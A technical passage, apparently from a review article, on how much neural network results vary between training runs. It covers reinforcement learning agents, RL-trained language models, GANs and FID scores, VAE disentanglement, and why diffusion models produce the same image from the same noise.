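Deterministic settings reproduce a network only if nothing changes between the runs. But manufacturers normally retrain a model because something has changed, such as new photographs, corrected labels or a software update. If changing one bit in one weight is enough to change a tenth of a network's answers, any of these could do the same. Even with the old seed, the new model may then differ from the old one as much as if the manufacturer had picked a new seed.

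The medical network's developers calculated its starting weights from a formula instead of choosing them randomly, and replaced random shuffling with a fixed order. Training became exactly repeatable, but the results still depended on how they divided the data into training and test sets. The standard deviation between divisions was 0.012 with a seeded shuffle and 0.031 with the fixed order. With only three divisions, the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that exact repeatability made the model less sensitive to its data.

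Exact repetition can mislead engineers who use it to test improvements. Suppose an engineer trains a network, changes one setting, retrains it with the same seed and finds that accuracy has risen by 0.3 points. The gain may be due to chance, even with the same seed, because the new setting also changed the course of training, and a one-bit change could have had an effect of similar size. To learn whether the setting helped, the engineer has to train both versions with many seeds and compare the averages.

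Other methods do make runs more alike. Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, to a small classifier, and the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.30 points. Averaging the outputs of several networks also helps. Summers and Dinneen found 10.7% disagreement between single networks and 2.0% between averaged groups of 20.

Training 20 networks takes 20 times as much computation as training one. Combining five snapshots of one network from different stages of a single training run avoided this extra training and reduced disagreement to 6.1%. Averaging predictions over flipped and cropped copies of each image as well brought it down to 4.6%. However, the finished system has to do far more computing for every image. The snapshots alone require five times the usual amount, and with at least 81 copies of each image the total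 is more than 400 times the usual amount.

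## Retraining reinforcement learning agents

Researchers test the run-to-run stability of reinforcement learning as they do for supervised networks, by retraining an agent with different seeds. They usually score the agent by its return, the total reward it collects in one episode, such as a game or an attempt at walking. Most early experiments used Atari games or simulated robots, because a simulator can supply millions of steps of practice.

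### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent ten times to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, move forward quickly. They used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and varied only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves, which plot return against training time, were so far apart that a standard test indicated they came from different distributions (p = 0.0016).

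The p-value is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and separating the five best from the five worst will always make them look like two different algorithms. But the experiment only had to show that such a split was possible, because researchers were comparing new methods with old ones on samples of this size. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported differing five-run averages for both TRPO and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), the method used for the delivery vehicle described earlier. It also mentions that several well-known programs included a search for the best seed.

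Henderson and colleagues also compared four algorithms on several tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average return and its 95% confidence interval for HalfCheetah and for Hopper, a one-legged jumper.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) |
| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
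| TRPO | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

On Hopper, TRPO's interval stays within 4% of its average, while DDPG's extends below half of its average. Both are RL algorithms, so knowing only that a method uses reinforcement learning is little help in predicting how stable its training will be. Results also depended on the software. With the same settings, three implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

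### Rechecking the Atari comparisons

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, asked how many published improvements would hold up over more runs. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then took the median over the games, as was usual. They drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

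Published comparisons on these games had mostly used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating a median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a true improvement of 25% took 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took 100. The median also has a bias that changes with the number of runs. For one algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of that algorithm's lead over a rival.

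Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems on Procgen, a set of 16 games, where several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. Some of the trouble came from how algorithms were scored rather than from seeds. CURL's developers had scored their algorithm by a maximum instead of its performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same generous rule to a rival algorithm, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

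Doing more runs was impractical because even five on the full set of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 GPU-days. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommended that researchers report intervals, show the whole distribution of scores, and replace the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs. This is now accepted practice in at least part of the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean for Atari games because a few unusually high-scoring runs can inflate an ordinary average.

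The interquartile mean is better suited to comparing algorithms than to assessing safety, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the runs, which a safety engineer would want to look at first. A confidence interval for an algorithm's average performance has a similar limitation. It narrows as researchers add runs, but a manufacturer installs only one trained agent, and adding runs doesn't reduce the variation between agents.

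Some researchers have proposed fixing the random seeds. Agarwal and colleagues object that results from fixed seeds do not show whether an algorithm would do well with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds may favour some algorithms over others.

### Exact repetition is possible

Fixed seeds can still make RL training repeatable. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone showed this for deep Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They gave each source of randomness its own seeded random number generator: the starting weights, the exploratory actions, the choice of stored experience for each update, and the number of idle moves at the start of a game. They also switched on deterministic GPU arithmetic. Five runs of 20 million steps then gave identical learning curves and weights.

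Next they varied one source of randomness at a time, again with five runs for each. They tested the trained agents from the same 100 starting positions, with each agent taking its highest-valued action, so that any difference came from the networks alone.

| What varied between runs | Average final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
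| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Choice of stored experience | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |

The last row comes from a version of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. This version was harder and required a slightly different test, so the row is not directly comparable with the others. The game's random events also had their own seed, so even training in a random environment can be repeatable.

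The ranking of the sources of nondeterminism is uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation behind a figure from five runs could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times that figure. When Nagarajan and colleagues compared each run's best score instead of its last, the figure for stored experience rose from 7% to 21%. Their results cannot show whether the sources differ much more in RL than in Summers and Dinneen's supervised experiments, where the effects were nearly equal.

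GPU rounding is the clearest example of how a tiny difference can grow. Agents in that group shared their starting weights and exploratory choices, and had the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps. Then rounding differences changed an action, the agents began to collect different data, and their scores drifted apart. The result also depends on when training stops. In the repeatable runs, the agent's score from a single starting position jumped sharply between tests 250,000 steps apart.

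The program produced exactly the same learning curve each time it ran on a given computer, but the curve differed between the two computers. Results in the German experiments with image classifiers also differed between computers.

*GzDRL* (2026), which connects RL to the robot simulator Gazebo, reports the same two results. It compares five runs of a hovering task with one seed and five with different seeds. The same-seed runs ended with identical parameters and a return of 18.43. The different-seed runs had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean.

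Training on a physical robot is harder to repeat, because nobody can reproduce the wind or the wear on a gearbox. But engineers could record everything the robot senses and every reward, then rerun the training program on the recording. If the arithmetic and the random numbers are the same, the program will choose the same actions as before and arrive at the same weights. An auditor could use this to check how a company produced its policy, but the company could not use it to predict what a second robot would learn.

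### How a few failed runs create most of the spread

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of the variation in DrQ-v2, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. They chose the five tasks with the largest relative spread and trained the agent 40 times on each. On the walking task, the average return was 769 out of a possible 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350.

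Few walkers scored near the average. Most learned to walk well, but several had made no progress halfway through training, and most of those never did. These failures can account for nearly all of the spread in scores. If a fifth of the runs scored 0 and the rest scored 964, the average would be 771 and the standard deviation 386, close to the measured values.

Bjorck and colleagues first tested three plausible causes:

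- Unlucky starts. They trained pairs of agents with the same starting weights and the same initial experience but different randomness afterwards. The scores within a pair were hardly correlated.
- An unforgiving task. They replaced a growing share of a good agent's actions with random ones. Its return fell gradually, so walking did not depend on getting every action right.
- Poor vision. They started agents with image-processing layers from a successful run, and the large spread remained.

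The first result seems to contradict Nagarajan and colleagues, who measured a large spread when only the starting weights varied. Both can be true because changing the weights alters the course of training, as almost any change would, but no particular set of weights is inherently good or bad. The algorithms and tasks also differed.

The actual cause was in the last step of the policy network, which uses tanh to squeeze each control signal into the range from −1 to 1. At an input of 0 the slope of tanh is 1, but at an input of 5 the output is 0.9999 and the slope only 0.0002. In the failed runs, the inputs to tanh had grown so large that the agent constantly pushed its joints to their limits. Because the slope was almost zero, the gradient was too, and the policy could barely change. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped from it.

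The most effective single fix was to rescale the vector of activations in the second-to-last layer to length 1. Bjorck and colleagues combined this with a penalty on large inputs to tanh and some extra training of the vision layers. Over 40 new runs, the walker's average rose to 964 and its standard deviation fell from 350 to 6. Across the five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82.

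Bjorck and colleagues then tried 16 more tasks and made some further changes for those that rarely give any reward. The average standard deviation over all 21 tasks fell to less than a third of the original. With only the first set of repairs, two tasks went worse than before. Four of the five tasks where results still varied most had rare rewards. In such tasks an agent must find a reward before it can learn anything, so early luck still affects the results. The study covers one agent and one collection of tasks, and they say that other algorithms may need other repairs. But the walker's instability came from a numerical fault that engineers could fix, and the repaired agent still learned by trial and error.

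### Repeated training of language models

The largest RL runs now train language models and are rarely repeated because they are so expensive. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems three times, using about 16,000 GPU-hours per run. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the success rate it would approach with unlimited training. The estimate was about 0.61, with a margin of error they put at ±0.02. They did their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, only once. It closely followed a curve fitted to its first half, which shows that a single run can be predictable, but doesn't show that a second run would end in the same place.

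Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, did one of the larger sets of repeated training runs. They trained models to solve programming problems, rewarding programs that passed a set of tests. They used two model sizes and three versions of the reward, which differed in the maximum size of the test inputs, and trained with three seeds for each combination. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most 0.5 percentage points for the models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion.

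The kinds of failure varied more. Under the strictest reward, the larger models gave wrong answers or crashed on 49.0% of the hard problems, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, or about four of the 123 problems. A full run took about 11,000 GPU-hours for the larger model and about 600 for the smaller one.

Papers that propose or compare training methods also report repeated runs, usually with three seeds. Many use GRPO, which makes an answer more probable if it earns more reward than the model's other answers to the same prompt. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) report accuracy on mathematics problems. *PRIOR* (2026) tests a model that answers questions about images, and starts RL from two versions of that model with different supervised training.

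| Study | Model | Standard deviation of average accuracy over three runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion parameters | 0.46 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion | 0.44 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | 0.6 billion | 0.90 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | 4 billion | 0.20 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion, first starting version | 0.19 |
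| *PRIOR* | 7 billion, second starting version | 1.08 |

These spreads are small, but each comes from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The spreads for the two starting versions in *PRIOR* differ almost sixfold, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 6% of the time.

Scores on single tests also vary more than averages over several tests. The model with 4 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.20 points overall but 5.1 points on AIME, a mathematics competition that supplied only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Some of that variation may not come from training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that changing only the seed used to generate answers moved the scores of already trained models by 5 to 15 points on small tests. For a model that solves 30% of 30 problems, independent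 random draws alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points. Averaging 32 attempts at each problem, as *The Illusion of Diversity* does, lowers that limit to 1.5 points.

Retrained models may also differ in ways that a single score doesn't show. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives AIME results for three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. On a single attempt, the models solved 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7% of the problems. When one correct answer in 256 attempts counted as solving a problem, they solved 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4%. The second run scored lowest with one attempt and highest with 256, though with only three runs this may be a coincidence.

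Not every project finds such small spreads. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, works with a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. The number of runs needed for each of two methods is roughly

n = 16σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 5 points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method and a gain of 2 points about 100. At 11,000 GPU-hours per run, the second comparison would take over two million GPU-hours. If σ were 0.5 points, a few runs of each method would be enough.

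Some language models fail outright, as Bjorck's walkers did. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models to play games in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to exploit each other. In one game, six of eight seeds learned to earn more, while the other two ended up always choosing the selfish move. The paper traces the failures to a mismatch between the probabilities computed while generating text and those computed during training, which is a software problem.

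So far, the repeated language-model runs look steadier than the early robot experiments. One likely reason is that these models had already been trained before RL. Kwok and colleagues found that such prior training usually made networks more stable in their experiments.

### Comparing RL with supervised learning

The walker's standard deviation of 350 can't be compared directly with the 0.26 points that Summers and Dinneen measured for image classifiers, because the units are different. The ratio between them therefore doesn't mean that RL is a thousand times less stable. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%, while designers choose the scale of a reward. If they multiply every reward by ten, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, although the agents behave exactly as before.

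Dividing the standard deviation by the average doesn't make spreads comparable between tasks. Suppose that agents average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, or 20% of the average. If the designers add one point for each of the 900 steps in an episode, the average becomes 1,000 and the standard deviation stays at 20, which is now only 2% of the average. The 7% spread in the hovering task therefore can't be meaningfully compared with percentages from other tasks.

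A retrained classifier's gains and losses on separate images largely cancel out in its overall score, whereas one different action by a retrained agent can change the rest of an episode and its return.

Outright failures are easier to compare if failure is clearly defined. A quarter of the LeNet5 classifiers that Pham and colleagues trained without fixed seeds failed to learn, about the same share as the failed walkers. Both are extreme cases, but the LeNet5 result shows that supervised learning can fail this way too. Another fair measure would be to run two trained policies on the same recorded situations and count how often they choose different actions, though RL papers usually report only scores.

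Language models trained by RL and by supervised learning can be compared directly because they can be given the same test. *SD-Search* (2026) reports results from five seeds for each of three 3-billion-parameter models that look up information to answer questions. The standard deviation of average scores across seeds was 0.8 points for the two models trained by RL and 0.7 points for the one trained by supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model started from a different version of the base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but any difference in stability was too small to show up in five runs.

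Seeds can also matter considerably in fine-tuning on fixed examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating such training with a new seed, which changed some of the starting weights and the order of the data. Scores varied between runs by about twice the test's usual error bar, even though the models used greedy decoding. In RL, variation can also come from sources other than the agent's choices. *LODESTAR* (2026) uses RL to train a component that adjusts the prompts of a frozen language model. Its three main runs differed only in how the program grouped and ordered the training questions. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.0054, while a rerun with the same training file changed the score by 0.0010. This suggests that the order of the questions mattered more than the remaining randomness, but a single rerun would land that close about one time in ten even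 if both mattered equally.

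## Retraining GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models

"The same result" can mean several things when someone retrains a generator, because there is no correct image for a given list of random numbers as there is a correct label for a photograph. Two generators may get equal scores for image quality, cover the same range of images (such as all ten digits), or turn the same random numbers into the same image. The last is the strictest test and the nearest equivalent to two classifiers agreeing on a photograph. Most GAN research reports only quality scores, so it matters what those scores can detect.

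### The Fréchet inception distance

The usual quality score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains the calculation. A program feeds both sets into Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers, or features, from its second-to-last layer for each image. It then fits a many-dimensional bell curve to each set and measures the distance between the two curves:

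FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. For a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real images, and an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the generated ones, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Lower is better, and a perfect match gives 0.

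FID depends heavily on the number of images. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared two sets of 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs and got an FID of 5.19. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports 76.0 for a similar comparison with 512 images. The true distance is about zero in both cases, but each covariance matrix Σ has about 2.1 million separate entries, and errors in estimating them raise the measured FID. Even 50,000 images may be too few. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial example in which estimates from that many samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order.

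A good FID also doesn't guarantee good images. Two distributions can have the same averages and covariances and still be very different, as *MIND* (2026) points out. *What FID Hides* demonstrates this with 512 images, made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the images' features matched those of real photographs. The images remained unrecognisable, yet their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a set of real photographs. Lucic and colleagues note that a generator that simply stored its training images would also score perfectly. FID can also disagree with human judgments of modern image generators, according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026).

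When retrained generators have nearly equal FIDs, then, their average quality is probably stable. The score can't show whether they produce the same images.

### A large comparison of GANs

Lucic and colleagues compared seven GAN variants and a variational autoencoder. The GANs differed mainly in their loss functions, and all but one used the same network design. For each model and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the step size. They then trained the model 50 times with the best combination, using different starting weights each time. The study took almost seven GPU-years.

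The table gives the average FID and its standard deviation over the restarts for three of their four datasets.

| Model | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN (the original loss) | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| NS GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
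| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

Most of these spreads are modest, and Lucic and colleagues call most of the models relatively robust to the starting weights. But the figures somewhat understate the variation, because the team excluded outliers from the averages and scored each run at its best point, which hides any later breakdown. The outliers were usually runs with a severe loss of variety or a failure to train. On CIFAR-10 the variational autoencoder had a larger spread than every GAN except LSGAN, so its ordinary loss did not make its scores steadier.

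Hyperparameters mattered more than random seeds. Lucic and colleagues found that GAN training was extremely sensitive to hyperparameters and that no variant was clearly less sensitive than the others. With enough hyperparameter search, nearly all variants reached similar scores, and a worse variant with a large search budget could beat a better one with a small budget. The researchers found no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed NS GAN, the original GAN with a small change to the generator's loss.

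The paper's own table only partly supports this conclusion. WGAN had a lower average than NS GAN on all four datasets, by only 0.1 on digits but by 13.7 on faces. However, WGAN's good settings for one dataset carried over less well to others, so its advantage depends on a new search for settings on each dataset. Rankings also changed between datasets, with WGAN-GP the worst GAN on digits and the best on faces.

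GAN variants with similar average scores are easy to misrank. On CIFAR-10, WGAN and WGAN-GP had average scores of 55.2 and 55.8. If the scores are normally distributed, comparing one training run of each would put them in the wrong order about 40% of the time.

### Mode collapse

A generator with mode collapse can still produce convincing images, but only of a few kinds, or even just one. Researchers often use the same term for mode dropping, in which the generator fails to produce whole groups of images found in the training data.

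Huang and colleagues explain how an ordinary GAN gets into this state. The discriminator scores each image separately, so a single boundary may be enough to separate all the real images from the generated ones. The generator can then lower its loss by moving all its images just past that boundary, and the loss doesn't reward spreading them over the rest of the data. R3GAN's relativistic loss scores real and generated images in pairs, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real image.

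Mode collapse reduces the variety of a generator's output, which makes the output more predictable. A fully collapsed generator produces the same image whatever noise it receives. Mode collapse can still make results differ between training runs, because two runs can lose different parts of the data. One digit generator might never produce a 4 and another might never produce a 7, yet their quality scores could be much the same.

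FID does react to missing groups: it got much worse when Lucic and colleagues removed whole classes from a set of real images. But FID combines variety and quality in one number. To measure the two separately, the researchers trained generators on simple shapes such as triangles, for which a program can estimate how far any picture is from a valid shape. Precision was the share of generated pictures close to a valid shape, and recall was the share of test shapes that the generator could closely reproduce. Many models had difficulty scoring well on both, even on this easy task.

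Huang and colleagues report that FID and recall ranked two GANs differently on CIFAR-10, a dataset of real photographs. StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but worse recall (0.47 against 0.57). Both StyleGAN-XL's discriminator and FID use a classifier trained on ImageNet, and earlier research had found that this overlap can improve FID without making the images look better to people.

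### How stable recent GANs are

On the three-digit test described earlier, DCGAN, a design from 2015, produced 99 of the 1,000 combinations and StyleGAN2 produced 940. The final version of R3GAN produced all 1,000, in much more even proportions. Its face images had an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

These results show that R3GAN can train well, but the main tables in Huang and colleagues give one score per model and don't report how much scores vary between seeds. They also found that training often fails when their recipe is changed, for example by using a larger step size or layers that normalise the data. Developers have still started to choose R3GAN for its stability. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) gives this as a reason for using it to generate images of embryos.

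R3GAN's penalties seem useful. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) reports results from five seeds of an older network design trained with the relativistic loss and no added regularisation. On CIFAR-10 the average FID was 21.0, with a standard deviation of 1.7. On handwritten digits, normally the easier task, the average was 101.8, with a standard deviation of 184.3. A single failed run could explain this, since four runs with an FID of 10 and one with an FID of 470 would have an average of 102 and a standard deviation of 184. One form of gradient regularisation reduced the standard deviation on digits only to 141.1.

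Enlarging a GAN can also require new settings. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, used a close approximation of R3GAN's loss, with its penalties, and found that training often diverged when they enlarged the networks without changing the settings. Diffusion models can usually keep the same settings at every size.

They traced the problem to how much the output changes in one training step. In a layer with normalised inputs, this change is proportional to the step size times the number of channels, which are the values the layer handles at each position in the image. Doubling the channels therefore doubles the change per step, which easily upsets the balance between generator and discriminator. Their remedy is to make the step size inversely proportional to the number of channels. With this rule they trained four sizes of GAN successfully. The largest, with 602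 million parameters, reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet in a single pass through the generator. Engineers can thus predict and prevent this kind of divergence, but how much successful runs differ from one another remains an open question.

### Whether latent variables keep their meaning

Researchers hoped that each latent variable in a variational autoencoder (each entry of z) would represent one feature of the picture, such as size or colour. They call such variables disentangled. A person could read them directly, so if training produced them reliably, the model would be easier to interpret than an ordinary classifier.

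Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that training on images alone can't guarantee this. A simple case shows why. Suppose that z₁ sets an object's size and z₂ its brightness, and that both are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

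These are also independent draws from a standard bell curve. A decoder can convert u₁ and u₂ back into z₁ and z₂ and produce exactly the same images equally often, so the images give no reason to prefer one description over the other. But changing u₁ alone changes both size and brightness.

The theorem extends this to two or more latent variables and to other distributions with independent variables. It also shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist. A method can succeed only if the network or the data happen to favour the description people want.

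Locatello and colleagues then tested whether this happens in practice. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths with 50 seeds on seven datasets. The pictures were simple, such as flat shapes or toy-like cars, and their features were known, so they could use six measures to score how well each latent variable matched a single feature.

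The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. These shares depend partly on the range of strengths tried, since a wider range would increase the share explained by the settings. Still, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

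Scores that a developer can compute without knowing the true features, such as reconstruction error, were little help in picking out the good runs afterwards. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing the setting that had worked best elsewhere. On the same dataset and measure, but with a new seed, this did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. With a different dataset and a different measure, the figure fell to 54.9%, little better than chance. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures don't always identify the same models as disentangled.

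If an engineer finds that the third latent variable controls size, this may no longer be true after retraining. Retraining can also reorder the hidden units in a supervised classifier, but the labels fix what each output means.

### Diffusion models that turn the same noise into the same image

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, found much closer agreement between diffusion models. When different models started from the same noise and removed it without adding further randomness, they often produced nearly the same picture, even when their network designs and training procedures differed.

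To measure this, they used a network built to detect copied images, which turns each image into a list of numbers. They counted two images as a match if the similarity of their lists was above 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. Even a similarity of 0.4 means a strong visual resemblance. They compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 samples of noise. Even the two least similar models produced matching images from about 70% of the samples. The GANs and variational autoencoders they tested lacked this property.

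Agreement between diffusion models can reflect memorisation, depending on the amount of training data. For a finite training set, the best possible denoiser has an exact formula. It estimates the clean image as a weighted average of all the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. Near the end of denoising, a single training image usually gets almost all the weight, so the result is a copy. Networks that are large for their dataset come close to this formula, and Zhang and colleagues found that they agree because they have memorised the same images. As the dataset grows, agreement falls at first, then returns once the dataset is too big to memorise. By then the models produce new images.

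Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, ruled out shared training images as the explanation. They split a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels, into two sets with no image in common, and removed near-duplicates. They trained one network on each set and generated images from both, starting from the same noise.

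| Images in each training set | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Distorted versions of training images |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new faces |

They compared the images by cosine similarity, which treats each image as a list of pixel values and gives 1 when the lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. As the training sets grew, the similarity between the two networks' images rose towards 1, while their similarity to the nearest training image fell. The same happened with photographs of bedrooms and with a second network design, for which 20,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels were enough. Larger images needed more training images, though not in proportion to their size.

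Results this stable across training runs are unusual. The classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained on the same 50,000 photographs still disagreed on about one test image in ten. The comparison is loose, because a generated picture can change slightly while a label can only change completely. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that generative models are inherently less repeatable than supervised ones.

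Quality scores also vary little. *NoiseRater* (2026) reports FID scores for a diffusion model whose training was continued from one checkpoint with three different seeds. The scores were around 60, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.13. Because the runs shared most of their training, they probably differed less than complete runs would.

### Why diffusion models agree

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) attributes the difference between diffusion models and GANs or variational autoencoders to the ambiguity in the size and brightness example. Rotating the latent variables of a GAN or variational autoencoder doesn't change the range of images it can produce, so two training runs can learn different rotations and produce different images from the same noise. A diffusion model doesn't have this ambiguity,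 because its noise has the same pixels as the image and the data determine a single best estimate of the clean image for each noisy one.

Noise in training also helps to remove the ambiguity in the earlier supervised example with two equal inputs, where any weights w₁ and w₂ that added up to 1 gave zero loss. Suppose that the inputs' common value has variance 1 and that the program adds independent noise with variance 0.5 to each input. The average squared error is then

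(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.5(w₁² + w₂²),

which has a single minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 0.4. The valley has become a bowl, and every run ends at the same place.

This can't be the full explanation, though, because the best denoiser for a finite training set memorises it. Two networks with no training images in common can agree only if both fall short of that optimum in the same way. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this shared departure from the optimum to a bias towards wave-like patterns that follow the edges and smooth areas of a picture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports their account for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but not for transformers, the design behind most language models. Diffusion models built on transformers also agree with each other, so something else must contribute.

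Wang and colleagues found that the networks agree partly for a simpler reason, because the average image and the covariances between pixels are almost the same in any two large random halves of a dataset. They calculated the images a linear denoiser would produce from these statistics alone, and they resembled the images from the real networks. When the training images were split so that the averages or variances differed, the networks agreed much less. The linear theory also modestly predicted which noise samples would lead to the most disagreement (a correlation of 0.33 over 1,000 samples). But it greatly underestimated the size of the differences, so the networks also learn things that vary between training sets.

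### Where the agreement breaks down

Networks can still disagree even with plenty of data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one starting point from which their two networks follow similar paths until about halfway, then produce different faces. Zhang and colleagues found that when diffusion models filled in missing parts of a picture, agreement between a convolutional network and a transformer dropped noticeably, although networks of the same type still agreed. Retraining only part of an existing model on a small dataset also made it agree less with a model trained from scratch.

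"The same noise" also needs to be defined carefully, because the program that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used adds fresh noise at every step. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) reran those trained networks while controlling the starting noise and the added noise separately. With the same added noise, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, or 0.89 if the starting noise differed. With different added noise, it fell to 0.02. Changing the noise in the middle of the process had the most effect.

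Emmerling and colleagues also got very similar pictures from two networks, each trained on a different set of just 500 butterfly images, as long as the added noise was the same. This suggests that agreement doesn't always require tens of thousands of images. The networks made only 50 passes through the data, which may have been too few to memorise it.

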